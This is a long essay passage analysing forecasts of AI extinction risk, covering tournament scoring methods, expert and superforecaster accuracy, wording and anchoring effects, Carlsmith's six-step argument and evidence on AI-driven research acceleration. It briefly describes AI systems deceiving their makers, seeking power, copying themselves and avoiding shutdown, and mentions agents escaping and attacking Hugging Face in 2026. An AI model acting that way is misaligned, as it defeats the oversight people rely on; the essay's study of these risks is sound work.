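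The pattern has a more innocent explanation, though. Someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans had no reason in 2022 to give an unusual forecast for 2024. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Something that doubles every ten years grows by only 15% in two years, but more than 200-fold between 2022 and 2100. So two people could disagree completely about which curve we're on and still make nearly the same short-range forecasts.

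Strongly worried people misjudged how unusual their views were, and this mistake is harder to dismiss. They may have taken their colleagues for a fair sample of opinion, which is the selection problem described earlier. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who reached 20% alone, from a single book, might still overestimate everyone else's number. Because the mistake is about other forecasters, strongly worried people could still be right about AI.

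### Paid to guess what others think

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's distance from that median. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

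To see why this might encourage honest work, imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could all win by saying 0. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the modelling. To win, they then have to do it too, because neither 0 nor 100 million would match that person's answer.

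The argument assumes that everyone who works hard on the question expects others who work hard on it to reach the same answer. That is plausible for many questions but plainly false for AI extinction, where people who have studied the risk for years give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. When diligent people disagree this much, forecasters win by learning what the other participants believe. A forecaster who privately believes the risk is 10%, but knows that superforecasters will say about 0.4%, earns as much by predicting 0.4% as a forecaster who believes that figure.

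The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so it's safe to assume that someone has read it. A large team helps less with an insight that takes years of AI research to acquire, or with results that a company keeps secret.

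There is evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to try. On questions with checkable answers, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group with no incentive to be accurate. This doesn't show that the person who best predicts others' views on extinction is also closest to the truth about extinction.

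The tournament's best scorers were the least worried, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that worried experts' estimates are too high. The median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, but that top fifth was five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together a lot, so they may have predicted each other better because they know each other well.

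A squared-distance rule also favors low guesses when the median is close to zero. If the median is 0.38%, a guess of 0.01% misses by 0.37 percentage points and a guess of 3% misses by 2.62 points. The second guess's squared error is about 50 times larger, even though the first guess is further off in ratio terms. So if people rely on their own beliefs when predicting others', worried participants score far worse than dismissive ones, regardless of who is right about AI.

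### Who saw the progress coming

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

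| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

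On questions that have since been resolved, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more than the experts. This counts against the view that hype inflated the experts' forecasts, since they had heard the most about AI and still predicted too little progress.

Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. But that treats the questions as independent, when all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve. If the correlation is 0.5 (an invented figure), the formula for overlapping warnings treats the four questions as equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 5, which is still meaningful evidence.

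However, this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person can be right about that but wrong about extinction. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. This rose to 1% when Hadshar and the other organisers asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Underestimating progress may therefore have made the superforecasters' estimate several times too low by their own reasoning. But the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups made the same assumption, so most of the relative gap must come from something else.

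The experts' advantage may not reflect special insight into AI. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, which improved more slowly than forecasters expected. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also more optimistic about the price of green hydrogen. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect a lot from it.

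Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. The least accurate forecasters were no more worried about the future than the most accurate ones, which is evidence against the idea that high estimates come from generally poor judgment.

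This last result is less informative than it sounds. Before the questions resolved, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made very similar short-range forecasts. Similar forecasts get similar scores, so accuracy on these questions could hardly have distinguished the two groups. The questions due in 2030 may be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

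Some good forecasters give higher estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mentioned two with excellent records, the group Samotsvety and the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus, which both put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster did. Metaculus gave a 1.9% chance of extinction by 2100 at the time, five times the superforecasters' median. These are only two examples, and the commenter, whose own estimates were also high, admitted that this might be why they noticed them.

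### Eight weeks with the other side

One objection to the tournament was that participants had to argue about AI alongside dozens of other questions, and might never have properly understood the opposing case. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

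Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that five-point fall wasn't all due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Publicity about AI risk lowered their estimates, rather than raising them as critics usually assume, because public attention to a danger makes action against it more likely.

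Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences in short-term expectations also explained little of it. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise about tenfold, to 1%.

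It would be worth asking the same 22 people again. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, though this isn't the finding the group had in mind.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and extremely low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A typical sceptic in this project therefore had a low p(doom) for this century but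 a high one for the next thousand years. Several sceptics called even a 1% risk alarming.

The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this needn't be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. I think that reply would be more convincing if the same kind of people hadn't given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold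 by 2025.

Both groups also named an unexpected crux, which was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people whose reasoning you trust change their view, they have probably learned something. That is sensible unless the peers are also relying on one another's views, as in the cascades described earlier.

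### The forecasts in 2026

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, alongside members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

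| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone's estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on how likely they think the rapid scenario is. If these two scenarios were the only possibilities, a person who accepted the panel's figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. If they gave it an 80% chance, they would put the risk at 8.4%.

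In 2022, the tournament's 30 AI experts gave a 12% probability to almost the same event without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts give a lower probability even when they do assume it. Publicity has grown in the four years between, and AI has improved faster than forecasters expected, but this has evidently not pushed every group of experts above 12%. However, the two groups are different people, and the tournament's experts may have been unusually worried to begin with.

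The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, so they do take some dangers from AI seriously. They doubt that a serious accident would escalate to the death of a large part of humanity.

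The public's answer is hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The samples and deadlines differ, but a typical person who sees a 35% chance of a disaster with 50 deaths should not find extinction likely. The form of the question probably explains much of the discrepancy. In the tournament's public survey, asking for odds instead of percentages drastically lowered estimates of extinction.

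Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact. In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, three years before the experts'. The public saw the same headlines but barely changed its estimate, which suggests that the forecasters were responding to what AI could do rather than to how much people talked about it. But the forecasters may just follow AI news more closely than the public does.

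### Could exposure explain the gap?

Nuclear experts, like AI experts, worry more than superforecasters about their own subject. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, compared with 0.074% among superforecasters. Their estimate is 7.4 times as high, close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI, so the cause of the gap probably isn't peculiar to the AI debate. It could still be exposure in a broader sense, since nuclear experts spend their working lives thinking about nuclear war. The same pattern could also arise because worried people are more likely to enter these fields, or because experts know more about the risks.

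The two groups gave almost identical estimates of the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't exaggerate every small probability. Scientists can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts from millions of years of data, so neither group's estimate is likely to depend much on what comes to mind easily. But experts on AI or pandemics have no particular reason to dwell on asteroids.

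The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. A general belief that the world is fragile could explain this more easily than talk about AI alone, and so could membership of a community that worries about all of these dangers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

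Self-selection may have affected both groups' estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did join may be more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Both effects would make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the real one, while the experts' ties to effective altruism would make it larger.

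If exposure did raise the experts' estimates, it probably did so before 2022. Neither project changed the sceptics' forecasts much, but the sceptics were experienced and already had settled views and reasons for them. If the first few exposures matter most, as in the trivia experiments, a tournament that recruits people who already know the subject will miss their effect. The organisers know which experts had attended effective altruism meetups, so they could compare the forecasts that attendees and other experts in the same field made alone, before the discussions began. If the attendees' forecasts were no higher, it would be hard to attribute the gap to their community. If they were higher, the organisers would still need to know what each attendee believed before going to the first meetup.

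## How far do question wording and vivid scenarios move the number?

People can give very different estimates of the same risk without learning anything new about it. In the forecasting tournament's public survey, college graduates gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 2%. When the organisers asked in a different way, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The experiments on repetition don't suggest an effect nearly that large. Some of the apparent effect of years of doom talk may therefore come from how people are asked, or from the stories they have in mind when they answer.

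### Percentages and "1 in X"

The survey's 912 respondents first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then estimated the chance of each disaster in the form "1 in X". Their median for human extinction from any cause dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

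Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She said on a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. That can sound small to someone who mostly sees percentages in election forecasts.

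The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which of them lowered the estimates. The format alone might have done it, because most people answer in whole percentages, which makes 1% the lowest answer above zero, while "1 in X" makes it easier to answer in thousands or millions. The examples alone might also have done it, by suggesting that a sensible answer falls within the range of probabilities listed for events such as being struck by lightning or becoming president. When Karger's team later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have had no number of their own, or they may have meant that the event was as unlikely as anything on the list. Being asked twice could also have made people think that their first answer was wrong.

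Randomly assigning people to four groups would separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X". In each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see common ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If estimates fell sharply only in the groups that saw rare events, the examples would be the cause.

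The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because the bigger denominator leads some readers to think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Someone who only wants to express "very unlikely" may have no sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 30 million. The same source suggests giving a risk in several formats, such as 5% and 5 out of every 100 people. That works for a medical treatment, but there is only one humanity, so for extinction the 100 would have to be imagined futures.

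Merely asking the question may push estimates up. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Any survey about extinction has to ask respondents to think about it.

As of 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second format on experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already thought about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter, since a factor of 100 instead of 600,000 would still reduce the experts' 3% to 0.03%. Grace and colleagues hope that quantitative training protects AI researchers from such effects. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk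 gave higher numbers, which makes a collapse in the estimates less likely.

Experts in a subject aren't always good at expressing what they know in numbers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who had to mark several probability estimates on a single line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They seem to have spaced the marks partly to look neat. These doctors had treated patients with the disease, while AI researchers estimating the risk of extinction have no comparable experience.

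### Anchors near 5%

People's estimates also shift towards numbers they have just seen, even plainly irrelevant ones, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

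Participants in the tournament saw far more relevant numbers. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. A critic noticed that four of the seven were 5% and that the AI experts' final median, 3%, was close to that. The earlier estimates came largely from people connected with effective altruism, so anyone who treated the four 5% figures as independent findings would also have shown correlation neglect.

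However, superforecasters had the same list. In private forecasts at the start, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%, according to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The list can't explain that gap unless it influenced the experts much more. The experts then halved their estimate during the tournament, which we wouldn't expect if they were afraid to stray from 5%.

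An anchor can also hold estimates down. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that others saw the 10% on the list as the "doomer" view and didn't want to look even crazier by going above it. The organisers could have measured the effect by showing the list to a random half of the participants after everyone had made a first forecast.

### Four questions for AI researchers

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 was better designed for studying wording, because it randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report these answers:

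| Cause and deadline in the question | People | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two rows are consistent, since adding a deadline can only lower the probability, but the third row doesn't fit. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet people who read about loss of control gave higher answers, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large in samples of this size. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 15.7% for the general question and 20.5% for loss of control. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster more believable.

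When the survey asked respondents to divide 100% among good and bad long-run outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" ones a mean of only 9%, about half as much as they gave these three. Yet that question covered at least as much as these three and assumed that human-level AI would exist, so its answers should have been higher.

These effects are small compared with the one in the public survey. Depending on the wording, the researchers' mean estimate ranged from 9% to 19%, and the median was always 5% or 10%. Wording affected their forecasts of timing much more. The typical researcher expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

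Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections that apply to every version of the questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of AI doomers, and some required respondents to assume that machines would surpass humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. The loss-of-control question did suggest a mechanism, in general terms, and got the highest estimates. Making the questions more concrete to meet van Erven's objection might therefore have raised the estimates.

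AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the suspicion that the result came from worried respondents. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the typical answer doesn't depend on long exposure to talk of doom. It also suggests that people reach 5% without much thought. One Effective Altruism Forum user proposed that 5% often means "can't rule it out", and asked why hardly anyone says 0.1%.

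A median of 5% also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. On the first question in the table, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The tournament's superforecasters disagreed even more, although reporting that "superforecasters say 0.38%" makes it look as if they shared a view. Excluding answers of zero, their highest estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

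Sometimes the wording changes after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a probability of 23%. But it had asked them what share of its expert panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

### Why a longer story can seem likelier

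The researchers' answers about loss of control resemble the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

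They found the same mistake among 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% with the invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, and they overlooked that relations could also be suspended for other reasons.

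*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes an explanation of the conjunction fallacy that doesn't depend on the appeal of a good story. People follow the rules of probability, it argues, but make random errors when they recall examples, and these errors sometimes put two close probabilities in the wrong order. If the errors were equal in both answers, however, this would happen at most half the time, so the 85% error rate on the Linda problem needs further explanation.

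"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a much longer story. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research, become far smarter than people and deceive their makers. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity with biological weapons. If such a story contains 15 developments, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 21% chance of happening. A reader who finds each step convincing will easily overlook this.

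P(doom) covers every route to disaster, not just the one in a particular story. A detailed scenario can legitimately raise a reader's estimate of p(doom) if it shows them a route they had thought impossible. Readers go wrong when they raise their estimate because the scene is easy to picture, as in the experiments on repeated imagining.

### Listing the ways it could happen

Breaking an event down into the ways it could happen is called unpacking, and usually makes the event seem more likely. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

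P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Listing the parts of A raises s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had missed or makes those possibilities more vivid.

In one of their experiments, 120 Stanford students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death for a random American. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave 58%, while those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave estimates that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The correct figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones. Unpacking therefore made the estimates more accurate for natural causes but much less accurate for unnatural ones.

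Suppose a person's support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and their support for getting through safely is 19, so their p(doom) is 1/20, or 5%. They then read a book that describes engineered viruses, autonomous weapons, hacked infrastructure and political manipulation. If this doubles their support for catastrophe, their estimate rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Another book could describe failures that lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, or how accidents held back nuclear power. If that doubled their support for safety too, their estimate would return to 5%. The writer chooses the order and length of each list, and most well-known AI scenarios go into more detail about the disaster than about how it could be avoided.

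Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples can lower them. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from "disease", perhaps because the examples distracted them from more common illnesses. A takeover story about invisible nanomachines might similarly make sceptics think AI catastrophe is less likely, if they assume it's the best route anyone could come up with.

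### Carlsmith's six steps

One way to resist a vivid story is to divide it into steps and estimate the probability of each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for one kind of disaster by 2070. The disaster involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works. He estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

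| Step | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
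| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He put the chance that strong incentives would be absent at 20%, because collections of narrow tools might do most jobs without any single system that plans. He gave the fourth step only 65% because he expected smaller failures to warn people first and companies have strong reasons to avoid losing trillions of dollars. His fifth step is uncertain because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control.

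He was unsure of the result. When he tried low and high values for each step, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His main estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on what he was thinking about. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for concern. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

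Raising each of the first five probabilities by 6 to 11 percentage points doubles the total to 10%. Slightly more pessimism or optimism at every step can therefore change the final number a lot. Dividing the question into steps makes a person's assumptions visible, but repeatedly hearing about catastrophe can still inflate the probability they give at each step.

Splitting a risk into parts can also be used to justify a number after the fact. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities and picks illustrative values that produce totals of 20% and 15%, within the ranges that Amodei and Musk have given. Nobody had asked experts for the four probabilities, so the values don't show how either man arrived at his number.

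### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Nate Soares replied to Carlsmith that this method biases the result downward. In his view, survival requires many successes, and any one failure can lead to disaster. If humanity has to get five things right and has a 70% chance at each, its chance of survival is only about 17%. This framing treats disaster as the default outcome, rather than safety as in Carlsmith's list of steps.

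The method failed in 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and says that people forget how much they should change their minds after each stage. For example, a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought at the start.

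The same problem could affect estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Someone who uses the average of 60% for every step gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The correct answer is 27%, because if the early steps happen, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps likely too.

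Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had happened, that adding steps tends to lower the final estimate because people avoid very high probabilities, and that disaster could happen in ways he hadn't listed. He therefore called his figure a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but he made the numbers in the two versions agree, so the second wasn't an independent check.

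Soares's objection shows that the bias is possible, but its size depends on how well the forecaster handles the conditional probabilities. Carlsmith did raise some of his estimates for later steps to account for the earlier ones. Making a single overall judgment doesn't fix the problem, because it hides how many things have to happen. The objection may also have become a slogan. Sempere wrote that he felt social pressure to simply accept it as a refutation of arguments by multiplication, when it should have been one consideration among several.

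Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suspects a bias in the opposite direction. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming. If companies have some incentive to build dangerous AI, they assume that no law or cost could stop them. If a pause can't last forever, they treat it as worthless. She called this a weak guess and possibly unfair. This bias would inflate the conditional probabilities that Soares wants to raise, since a person who treats each pressure as irresistible will give every step a probability close to 100%.

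A feedback loop illustrates Grace's point. Suppose an AI improvement worth 1 unit helps produce another worth half a unit, which helps produce one worth a quarter, and so on. The total is 2 units, and then progress from this source stops. If each improvement is worth 90% of the last one, the total is 10 units. The total grows without limit only if each improvement is worth at least 100% of the last one. We can know that AI improves AI without knowing which of these cases we are in.

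### Foom, then and now

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI self-improvement on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that could improve its own design could go from unimpressive to far beyond humans in weeks or even hours. He cited evolution, which made fairly modest changes to the ape brain and produced humans who could reach the Moon. He thought a single project might therefore overtake the rest of the world.

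Hanson thought that most progress comes from a huge number of small innovations spread across many organisations. Earlier accelerations, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, had changed whole economies rather than giving one village or factory control over everyone else. He expected machine intelligence to bring extremely fast growth, perhaps with the economy doubling every few weeks, but he thought many competing firms that trade with each other would share that growth. The main disagreement was about whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

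Later events gave both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. General learning methods, trained on enormous amounts of data, worked for translation, programming and mathematics. This fits Yudkowsky's belief in general intelligence better than it fits a world of separately built tools. But the leading systems need vast data centres and thousands of employees, and several companies have similar systems, as Hanson would have predicted.

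AI researchers' opinions on an intelligence explosion hardly changed as public attention grew. Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them was 10% in all three surveys. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. If talk of an intelligence explosion had been inflating these estimates, 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, would have been a likely time to see it.

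The evidence since then is stronger. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. So the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about now exists and is strong enough to measure.

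This doesn't settle whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Suppose AI's research ability takes a year to double, and each doubling halves the time to the next. The second doubling would take six months, the third would take three, and the whole series would be over within two years. But if each doubling also takes twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes a year. Shortages of computing power could slow progress further, because even a very capable AI would have to wait for its experiments to run. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may be slower on vaguer ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

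A few days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If that lab is Anthropic, METR's finding and the new forecast are mostly one piece of evidence.

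### What could justify a higher estimate?

Some estimates have risen. Metaculus put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1.9% when the tournament's results came out. By March 2026, its estimate for extinction or near-extinction from all causes was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. The events aren't quite the same, but a rise from 1.9% to 3% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Three years of unexpectedly fast progress could easily provide that evidence without any bias.

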